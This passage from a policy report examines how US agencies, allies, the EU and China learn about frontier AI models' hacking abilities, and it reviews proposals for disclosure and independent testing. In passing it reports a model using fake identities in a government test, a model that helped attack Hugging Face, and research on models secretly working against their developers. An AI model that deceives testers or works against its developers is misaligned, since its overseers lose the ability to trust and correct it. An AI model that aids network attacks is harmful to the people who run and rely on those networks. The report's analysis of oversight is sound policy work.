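CISA helps run the classified testing process and has to turn what the government learns about models into advice for hospitals, utilities and federal agencies. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have eliminated 1,083 of CISA's 3,732 posts, or 29%. Most of this reduction happened before Congress, which decides the agency's funding, had acted on the proposal. By June 2025, four months before that fiscal year began, roughly 1,000 people had already left, about 600 of them by accepting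 a second buyout offer. According to an internal memo, virtually all the senior officials had gone. Even if Congress funded the posts again, that would not bring back the staff who had left.

The administration argues that CISA had strayed from its main job of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. CISA has largely stopped supporting state and local election officials, for example, and Trump officials accused it of censorship in its work on misinformation. The number of people defending networks may therefore have fallen by less than the 1,000 who left. But CISA also lost much of its leadership, and one former senior official told Axios that the agency was "undoubtedly doing less".

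When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the administration was proposing further cuts, and its nominee to lead CISA had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, so the agency had much of the information it needed, but it had fewer people to act on it. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that meetings with companies achieve little unless the government also has people to turn them into policy and ask network operators what the findings mean in practice.

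The government has since begun to rebuild CISA. In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that it probably needed around 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. On 25 November the White House announced that the agency had added more than 200 people, expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months and had waived its hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that, according to figures cited at a hearing on 19 November, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. If nobody else leaves, CISA will still be about 400 to 600 employees short of its January 2025 size after this hiring, depending on whether the hearing figures already counted the first 200 recruits.

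CISA's workload has grown in the meantime. Federal agencies must now fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

### How a shortage becomes ignorance

A team with little time may run a test only a few times. Suppose a model can break into a simulated network on one attempt in five. A team that makes three attempts has a 51% chance of seeing only failures, and may then report that the model cannot do it. An attacker who makes 20 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, and would then know more about what the model can do than the government does.

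A weak harness can produce the same mistake no matter how many attempts the team makes. Improving a harness takes skilled people's time, and Executive Order 14409 gives officials at most 30 days.

Thirty days is also only a fifth of the time it took to build Zero Energy. A team without a suitable range when the model arrives must use its old tests, which may be too easy to show how much better the new model is. Even UK AISI is under pressure. In an August advertisement for a programme manager, it said that its cyber team would have to "move faster" and deliver more complex evaluations over the next twelve months.

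Checking test results also takes staff. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can appear to have completed a task correctly while making a huge mistake along the way. Testers have to read long transcripts to find such mistakes, and a small team is more likely to look only at the final score.

Agencies also need staff who can explain test results to the people who use them. An officer planning an operation needs to know whether a score of 60% came from a test with active defenders, and someone with both the technical knowledge and the security clearance has to explain this. If an agency has only two or three such people, the officer may get the score without the explanation.

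More money would not solve all of these problems. UK AISI has far more funding than CAISI, but Anthropic still withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release.

### The hiring programme ordered in June

Executive Order 14409 gave the government's personnel office until 1 August to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a programme that predates the order by about six months. The Tech Force aims to recruit roughly 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year terms. By May it had made about 200 hires, but only around 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

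FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that by November Tech Force had reached about half its goal. Kupor, who runs the personnel office, said the programme was "going really well". It was already growing before the order, so the order may not have caused the increase. The total includes engineers of every kind, not just cybersecurity specialists.

Five hundred engineers replace only about 3% of the more than 16,500 IT staff the federal government had lost under Trump by June. Early-career recruits can patch systems and write software, but they are less likely to know how to get the best performance out of a new model. Those who learn may leave when their two years end.

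### What governments can do with the people they have

A government can recruit people who know frontier models well, as UK AISI has done. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI, despite its small budget, has attracted Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington.

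CAISI also has access to more expertise than its headcount suggests, because specialists from the NSA and other agencies can help with its tests through the TRAINS taskforce. The NSA's budget is secret, so the funding of its AI Security Center cannot be compared with CAISI's. The NSA may well have more hacking expertise than any developer, but it has reportedly still needed Anthropic's engineers to show it how to use Mythos.

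### Borrowed staff and donated credits

Developers also help governments in ways that could affect how independent the tests are. OpenAI, xAI and Google are among the Tech Force's partner companies, which provide training, nominate their employees for temporary government service and will eventually help people who leave the programme find private-sector jobs. Managers who join take unpaid leave from their companies.

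An engineer on leave from OpenAI would be valuable in a test of an OpenAI model because she would know which prompts and tools suit it. But she would expect to return to a company that could lose sales if the results were alarming. If she tested an Anthropic model instead, she might learn a competitor's secrets. The government could bar her from both tests, but it would lose her help where it was most useful. It is unclear whether the Tech Force will place any of these employees in model testing.

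In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a new biosecurity initiative, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology industry group techUK. This is about three times UK AISI's regular annual funding, but it is not for the institute. The companies set the prices of their models, so the credits may cost them much less than £200 million. Credits can also be used only on the donor's models. A tester who relied on them could run hundreds of attempts with those models and only a few with a competitor's model, which would make the competitor's model look weaker or safer than it is.

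OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may simply want better tests, but it also benefits if voluntary testing works well enough that Congress sees no need to make testing compulsory.

Government testers have published unwelcome results even though they depend on developers. UK AISI relied on Anthropic for early access to the company's next model, but still reported that Mythos 5 had used fake identities in a test. Public money for staff and tokens would make it easier for testers to risk publishing such results, but only the developer can supply a model before its release.

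## Who inside a state knows what its AI systems can do?

In April 2026 the NSA was using Mythos Preview, while CISA, which helps hospitals and power companies defend themselves, could not run it. The two agencies would have given different answers about whether "the government" knew what the model could do.

### Who could run Mythos Preview, and when

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a company official said Anthropic had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The official would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. On 19 April Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using the model. One source said others in the Defense Department were using it too. Two days later Axios reported that CISA still had no access and that CAISI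 was reportedly testing the model. CISA therefore had only Anthropic's account of the model, while CAISI could check that account and the NSA could try the model in its own work.

The Treasury, which helps protect the financial system, was still negotiating for access to the model, although the bank JPMorganChase had been able to use it as a launch partner since 7 April. Six weeks later, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury a leading role in creating the government's classified test.

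Civilian agencies without Mythos also heard little about it from the agencies that had it. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reports that agencies' technology chiefs were frustrated with the Office of the National Cyber Director and had begun asking companies what the model could do. By then, the NSA had been using it for at least seven weeks.

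CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about nine weeks after the announcement, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model. It issued a binding directive on securing federal networks the same week, so its staff had probably written most of the directive before they could run the model themselves. Anthropic had released the next version, Mythos 5, on 9 June.

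By 6 July, a CISA team that runs hacking exercises across government was using Mythos to search federal software for flaws. Two people told Reuters that the search had already found many, according to *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. Reuters could not establish how serious the flaws were.

Nobody has publicly explained why CISA waited so long. The agency was short of staff and had little support in the White House. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with Trump's thinking, who said Trump associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. But Anthropic chose the model's first users, and it may simply have prioritized companies whose software millions of people run.

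### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. On 27 February, after the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview three days earlier, and officials probably did not know what kind of model they were cutting themselves off from.

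The Pentagon applied the label under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of them, along with Trump's wider ban (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). On 8 April, a day after the Mythos announcement, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

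The two rulings barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk. CISA, a civilian agency, was therefore allowed to use Mythos in April but did not have it, while the NSA was using it despite the Pentagon's label. The six-month phase-out may have covered the NSA, although a phase-out normally applies to products an agency already has.

The courts reached different final decisions as well. On 27 August the California judge permanently blocked the first designation, ruling that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law behind the first designation concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system, while the law behind the second covers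 that risk from "any person". Anthropic has challenged the September ruling.

The administration argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that limits how it may use a product. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation, but the appeals court accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even without such access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court cited times when the model had refused the government's requests, though Anthropic later resolved them.

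Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated this case on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as objecting that Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development and battlefield management. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or anything Anthropic refused to allow. His answer does not rule out the NSA using Mythos to search for software flaws. In May he had called the model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with.

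A government has reason to study a model it would not rely on in a war, because foreign hackers may use that model or a similar one. But the label bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though they may use it for other customers. An engineer who builds a military system may therefore be unable to check it with Mythos, while an NSA team could. Mondaq also mentions a 30 September deadline for the Pentagon to end all its activities involving Anthropic. Neither the NSA nor the Pentagon has said publicly whether the deadline applied to the NSA.

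### Where a test result can stop

Suppose NSA specialists discover that a new model can take control of a device that many water companies use to run their pumps. The companies' engineers most need to know this, but the result can stop at several points before it reaches them.

If the result is classified, reading it requires a security clearance and a secure place to do so, and a small water company probably has neither. CISA could send the company an unclassified warning, but the NSA would have to agree on what it could reveal. The warning may therefore contain little detail, like December's cryptography warning, which did not name the weak system.

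The result may not even reach CISA. If the NSA uses the same flaw against foreign pumps, it may put the result in a compartment closed to CISA's analysts. CISA's director might learn more, because the NSA's director must consult him before deciding that a model is covered. But he could be unable to explain the decision to the staff who write the warnings.

Even an unclassified result may not reach other agencies that need it. Someone at CAISI who finds that a model is unusually good at attacking water systems has to know whom to tell at CISA, and CISA needs someone free to act on the finding. Officials from both agencies can meet through the TRAINS taskforce, but it does not help a technology chief at a department that does not take part.

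### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

In the spring of 2026, two parts of the administration each wanted to lead model testing. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reports that Commerce officials were resisting a plan by national security aides to give intelligence agencies a bigger role. One person described the dispute as a "knife fight". The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

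The argument for involving the intelligence agencies is that a model able to find and exploit flaws on its own is a security matter, and they know more about hacking than a standards body does. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supported giving the NSA early access, saying "it would be insane not to do that". But he also wanted Commerce to have a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). CAISI, which does Commerce's testing, already had agreements with the main developers and, as a civilian body, could publish its findings.

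The dispute soon affected what the public could read. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Six days later the page announcing them was gone, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered it taken down while they completed the executive order.

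By mid-May officials expected the NSA to play a key role, and classified testing was a possibility, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. The order Trump signed on 2 June assigned the classified test to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and required them to consult Commerce. It did not create a centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Some officials complained that the new group would repeat work CAISI was already doing.

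Duplication can be useful because a second team may find the first team's mistakes, but it works badly when the teams do not share what they have. If CAISI does not pass the unreleased models it receives to the NSA, the agency may never run its classified test on them.

### The halt in CAISI's publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that National Cyber Director Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing and sharing results inside the government. The article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also notes that a section on AI threats in Trump's national security memorandum names security officials but not CAISI.

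A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. She did not explain why publication had to stop. A temporary halt could make sense while the agencies decided which results to classify, because publishing a score just before classifying the test behind it would defeat the purpose of classifying it.

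On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), cites the Wall Street Journal article as its source for the halt. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's findings, and that its public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

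During the halt, CAISI still published its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July, and joined in publishing the incident practices in October. But the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why reports on certain AI systems had stopped. One explanation that fits these facts is that officials still allowed CAISI to criticise Chinese models but not to publish results on American ones. The Kimi K3 report did include scores for the best American models, though only for comparison.

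Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit technology companies, though neither former official is reported to have given an example. Others argue that a small centre would gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. CAISI's apparent lack of influence on the June export controls gives this argument some weight.

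An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one. If CAISI formally answered to a White House office, Congress could ask that office which reports it had delayed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force, whose members include Emil Michael. Clayton now leads the administration's work on AI, although the intelligence agencies did not get their evaluation centre in June.

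### What legislators can learn

Classifying a test changes which members of Congress can see its results. CAISI belongs to NIST, which the House science committee oversees. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA and hear from it in closed sessions. When officials move testing from CAISI to the NSA, the science committee's members lose a source of information.

Members of the intelligence committees can learn more, but they cannot freely repeat it or bring in an outside expert to check it. When an unnamed official disputed Senator Warner's claim about classified systems, other senators could not have judged from the public exchange who was right.

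Legislators without access to secret information can write to the departments, but they may not get an answer. In October the science committee's senior Democrat was still demanding that the Commerce and Energy secretaries respond to earlier requests (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Those requests may not have concerned AI testing, but Commerce would have to answer any questions about CAISI.

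### The evidence, party by party

The table applies the four kinds of knowledge to Mythos Preview. The model's existence was public from 7 April, when Anthropic published some of its scores, so the first two columns cover only what each party learned before then or beyond what was public. "Documented" means Anthropic or the party itself has confirmed the knowledge on the record. "Reported" means the evidence comes from unnamed or second-hand sources. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence, though the party may still have the knowledge.

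| Party | That it existed, before 7 April | Test results beyond Anthropic's published ones | Performance against real targets | What other users do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| NSA | Unknown | Reported | Reported | Unknown |
| Cyber Command | Unknown | Unknown | Reported | Unknown |
| CISA | Reported | Unknown | Reported | Unknown |
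| CAISI | Reported | Reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| White House | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Congress | Unknown | Unknown | Documented | Unknown |
| Allies | Reported | Documented | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic's knowledge of real targets comes mainly from searching real software, and it may not have seen the full results from classified networks. Cyber Command's mark for real targets rests on General Rudd, who runs both the command and the NSA and could have learned of the tests in either job. His staff at the command may know much less. The mark for Congress rests on Warner's statement, which proves that a senator was told about the tests but not that he repeated the account correctly. The marks for allies describe Britain, where UK AISI published its own evaluation.

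The last column is the most uneven because Anthropic can see its records of its customers' requests, but there is no public evidence that any of the government bodies can.

### Britain and other allies

In April, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI, according to Axios. A British intelligence agency could therefore use an American model seven weeks before CISA could. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre work together, so testers who know the model can talk to people who know British networks. As a result, Peter Haigh could say publicly, on the day of the Zero Energy results, what they did and did not mean for British companies.

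Relying on one entry point makes a state's access easier to lose. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, Britain's intelligence agencies may also have lost early access to it, unless they had a separate arrangement. The United States has several routes to a model, so an agency that loses one can still ask another agency for help, provided the two are in contact. In Britain, too, some knowledge is secret. GCHQ does not publish what it learns from using these models, and some of the institute's staff may not know it.

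Allies that have no frontier developer depend on the companies or the American government for access to frontier models. Harris and Cho report that the export controls of 12 June barred "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The wording made no exception for allied governments. When Commerce began to lift the controls on 26 June, it let American institutions back first. According to Fortune, OpenAI said the same day that, at the administration's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the American government had approved. An Australian or Japanese cyber agency that wanted to test GPT-5.6 that week needed the American government's consent as well as OpenAI's.

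The August framework did not settle what allies can expect. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that it was unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. An ally can wait some months for an open-weight model of similar ability. American agencies may also share their findings through long-standing intelligence partnerships, though the public would not normally hear about it.

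### The European Union

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over information, and to evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or the model may pose an EU-wide risk. American agencies lack this power. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

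The Commission has no intelligence service, however, and each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The French and German cyber agencies know their own governments' networks and the groups that attack them. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, but it does not give these agencies that power for intelligence work. The division resembles the one between CAISI and the NSA, except that it is between a European institution and 27 governments. The Commission could learn that a model is very good at attacking industrial systems without knowing which French power stations are vulnerable, while a French agency that knew this might have to ask for the test results.

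The Commission's power to question developers is also tied to the European market. A company that delays a model's European release may be able to delay the Commission's questions too. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, and no customers had access to the unnamed OpenAI model that helped attack Hugging Face.

### China

Outsiders know a good deal about some Chinese models but very little about what the Chinese state knows. CAISI and UK AISI can test the open-weight models of companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, but these tests don't cover models that Chinese companies have not released or versions that a Chinese intelligence service may have retrained for hacking.

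Chinese law gives the state ways to obtain this knowledge. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. If an AI model finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router, the ministry should hear of it quickly. But these laws don't show how the state uses its powers, and it is not publicly known whether Chinese intelligence agencies test models before release, how well they do so, or whether they share the results with the people who defend Chinese hospitals and power stations.

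The best public evidence of what the Chinese state knows about AI's cyber capabilities comes from Anthropic, an American company. If Anthropic correctly attributed the GTG-1002 campaign, hackers working for the Chinese state had learned first-hand how Claude performed against live targets by September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

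## Which proposals would close which gap?

Most proposals for telling governments sooner about AI models' hacking ability would reveal that a model exists or how it scores in tests. Few would reveal what users do with it, and several would send nothing directly to the agencies that defend networks.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous abilities

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a similar practice for AI. A government office, the clearinghouse, would collect evidence of dangerous abilities and pass it to people who can prepare for them:

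1. A finder discovers the ability. This may be the developer, a testing firm, a government tester or an outside researcher.
2. The finder reports it to the clearinghouse on a standard form.
3. Clearinghouse staff work out what kind of danger the report describes and how serious it is.
4. They send it to a group of agencies responsible for that danger. CISA would lead the group for hacking.
5. The agencies verify the report and respond, for example by getting critical systems patched. They take the gravest cases to the president and the National Security Council.

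In one invented example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. CISA confirms the result and finds it alarming. The developer tightens security around the model, and agencies use it to find flaws that need patching. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks on American infrastructure achieve little.

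Under such a scheme, CISA could have learned of Mythos Preview before 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using it, because the company had already seen signs during training that the model was strong. But CISA could not run the model until about 10 June, so it could not have confirmed the result as it does in the example.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the clearinghouse would cost about $8 million a year, including $6 million for 15 staff, and would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The estimate excludes testing, which they want Congress to fund separately at CAISI. They also consider CAISI a possible host for the clearinghouse. If CAISI hosted it without more money from Congress, little of its regular $10 million budget would be left for testing.

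Companies worry that officials will leak their secrets or use a report against them. O'Brien and colleagues propose exempting trade secrets from freedom of information requests, protecting companies from regulatory liability, and never collecting a model's architecture, training data or training methods. These measures are a good answer to most of the worry, because an agency can prepare for what a model does without knowing how the developer built it.

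Deciding what a developer must report is harder. Many of the experts interviewed considered existing definitions of a dangerous ability too vague. An unsure developer may report very little, or report everything and swamp the clearinghouse. One proposal is a common standard like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts flaws by the response they need.

One provisional list of agencies that would receive reports on models' hacking abilities includes parts of the Energy and Treasury departments but not the NSA. Excluding the NSA would keep knowledge of these abilities mainly among defenders, but they would lose the help of an agency that knows a great deal about foreign hackers.

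### Reports that competitors also see

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to governments, independent experts and one another. Only governments would learn about current and planned training. Governments, the experts and developers that contributed their own reports would all learn about test results, incidents and safeguards.

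For hacking, a developer would report evidence that its model can find flaws, write exploits or break cryptographic systems. It would also report cases in which someone used the model to break into a network or write malicious software, so governments would learn something about how people use it. Anthropic published such information about the GTG-1002 campaign, but voluntarily and about two months after the attacks. The incident practices of October 2026 do not cover attacks that people direct, so this scheme would fill that gap.

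Kolt and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their proposal or settle which agency would receive which reports, though they suggest that cyber agencies may be the best recipients for reports on hacking. They acknowledge that a duty to report test results may discourage companies from testing thoroughly. In response, they propose protecting companies from legal liability for what they report, punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting, and having independent auditors check for misreporting. But a company would still have a commercial reason to avoid a test that might delay a release. A rule about which tests it must run would address this problem more directly.

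Sharing with competitors would also need exceptions. In December, AI companies told the government about a weakness in current encryption and kept the details from the public. If every participating developer had received those details, many more people could have leaked them.

### Access to undisclosed models

The America First Policy Institute wants officials to learn about a model as soon as it matches or beats the best one its developer already has, even if the developer never plans to release it. The institute offers three ways to do this:

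- Officials could interpret Executive Order 14409's words about models "under development" to include undisclosed models. Developers would still take part voluntarily.
- The president could require leading companies to submit such models to agencies including the NSA and the Treasury.
- Companies could report to the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI, perhaps every month, on their best undisclosed models. The reports would include test scores, the computing power devoted to running the models, and weaknesses in the models and the systems around them.

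Under the first two options, an agency could run a model against its own networks and learn how the model performs on real targets. Under the third, which relies on reports, it would learn only that the model exists and how it scored in the developer's tests. The institute gives no cost for any option, but reports should be the cheapest because agencies would not need to run anything. The institute also does not say which law would allow the president to compel companies to hand over models.

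Agencies could receive far more models than they can test, because each checkpoint in a training run may be slightly better than the last. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the order's framework was meant for a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not "incremental version numbers", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The institute favors a stricter rule because a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by altering a model slightly or claiming that it did not intend to release that version.

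The institute would measure a model's ability with the NSA's classified benchmark. A developer cannot run this benchmark, so it may not know when it has to disclose a model. Combining the options would ease both problems, because monthly reports could show when a model had improved sharply on ordinary tests, and agencies could then ask for access to only that model.

### Outside checks on the NSA's test

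In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published two proposals for strengthening Executive Order 14409. One would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors of the government's tests. These centres do research for federal agencies, and their contracts restrict other work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

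This would make test results more reliable but would not reveal models the government doesn't already know about. The federation considers the added time and expense manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time is the greater difficulty, because if a developer provides access for 30 days and an assessor needs ten of them, the NSA has only 20 left unless the two work side by side.

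The assessors would also not be fully independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. Even so, a second team could find a wrongly graded answer or a badly configured network if it had the expertise and permission to look.

The public would see little of the process even with an outside assessor. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety rules, where the government publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. A research centre with security clearance could check secret tasks without publishing them, but outsiders would have to trust both its judgement and the NSA's.

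The federation's other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA. A power company could then check whether it qualified for early access to a model. Publishing the criteria would cost little, and nobody would learn from them how well any model can hack.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre for the Commerce Department. The federation argues that the centre could compete with industry for staff in a way that an ordinary government office cannot. This would address the shortage of specialists that limits CAISI, but it would not oblige any company to provide a model.

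### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the dates of the attack support it.

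Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from the testing organisation METR "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It may ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, but METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

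These researchers could learn about an undisclosed model while only Anthropic's staff could use it, and could check the company's claims against its test records. They may also learn how customers use the models, but could publish less about that. A government would benefit only if what they learned reached it, and no public evidence shows that METR must report to the NSA, CISA or any other cyber agency. Unless a private arrangement exists, an agency would see METR's findings only when the public did.

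OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Again, there is no public evidence of a duty to report to a cyber agency. The assessors also may not concentrate on hacking ability. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about models that secretly work against their developers, not about how well a model can attack a network for a user.

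These arrangements are mostly privately funded. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for another evaluation, and that each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That sum covers much more than evaluators.

Anthropic compared its six evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of inspectors. Six people probably cannot check everything Anthropic does, but a single evaluator with the right access could notice that the company had a new model, which is the fact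 a government finds hardest to discover from outside.

As an alternative, O'Brien and colleagues mention stationing government auditors inside each frontier developer, which could give officials such knowledge directly. They note that the auditors might have to come from an agency other than NIST, which is not a regulator. Companies would probably resist government auditors more strongly than a visit from METR, because the auditors' findings could lead to new restrictions.

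### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Besides the auditors and the process for controls due by 31 December 2026, the meeting on 3 December set two goals for 31 January 2027, Channel NewsAsia reports. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and they will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet to review whether the company is keeping to the accord. The White House statement on the meeting, as reported, does not mention any duty to send the auditors' or committees' findings to a cyber agency.

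The accord would therefore mainly inform a company's own managers and directors. It could still help governments indirectly. For example, an auditor might have pressed OpenAI to improve the monitoring that missed the Medicare breach. But once the company found the next breach, the government might not hear of it any sooner.

Companies will presumably pay for the audits. A company that chooses its own auditor may choose one that is unlikely to cause trouble, though the auditor can tell an independent board committee when managers ignore a warning. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence.

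### State laws and compulsory testing

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic supported Illinois's audit law, SB 315, and New York's RAISE Act, and describes both as transparency bills. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law is known to give the NSA or CISA a developer's test results. Those agencies could learn what a state had collected if the state shared it or the company had to publish it.

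A state's own cyber agency may not learn much from a transparency law either. California has one, SB 53, which Anthropic also supported, but the state's cybersecurity centre still relied on second-hand accounts for its April warning about Mythos Preview. This is only one case, and the centre may have known more than it published.

Under state laws, companies can also face different rules in different states, although a state can act while Congress is still debating. Developers would bear most of the compliance costs, and states would need staff who could understand the information they received.

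In the essay that The Decoder describes, Amodei argues that transparency laws are no longer enough. He wants compulsory tests by qualified outsiders for hacking and three other dangers, and a government agency that can block or withdraw a model. He compares this to inspecting aircraft before they enter service. Under these rules, the government could obtain test results without the developer's consent, but models that a company never planned to release might go untested unless the law covered internal use. Anthropic could also afford the tests more easily than a small competitor could.

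### Spies and central stores of secrets

The Congressional Research Service warned that hackers could steal model details from a federal store. How much they could steal depends on what the government collects. The clearinghouse proposed by O'Brien and colleagues would leave out model architecture and training methods. Kolt and colleagues would have developers give governments the locations of their data centres and lists of known flaws in the software the developers use. A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to plan a break-in at the developer, and defenders don't need it to prepare for what the model can do.

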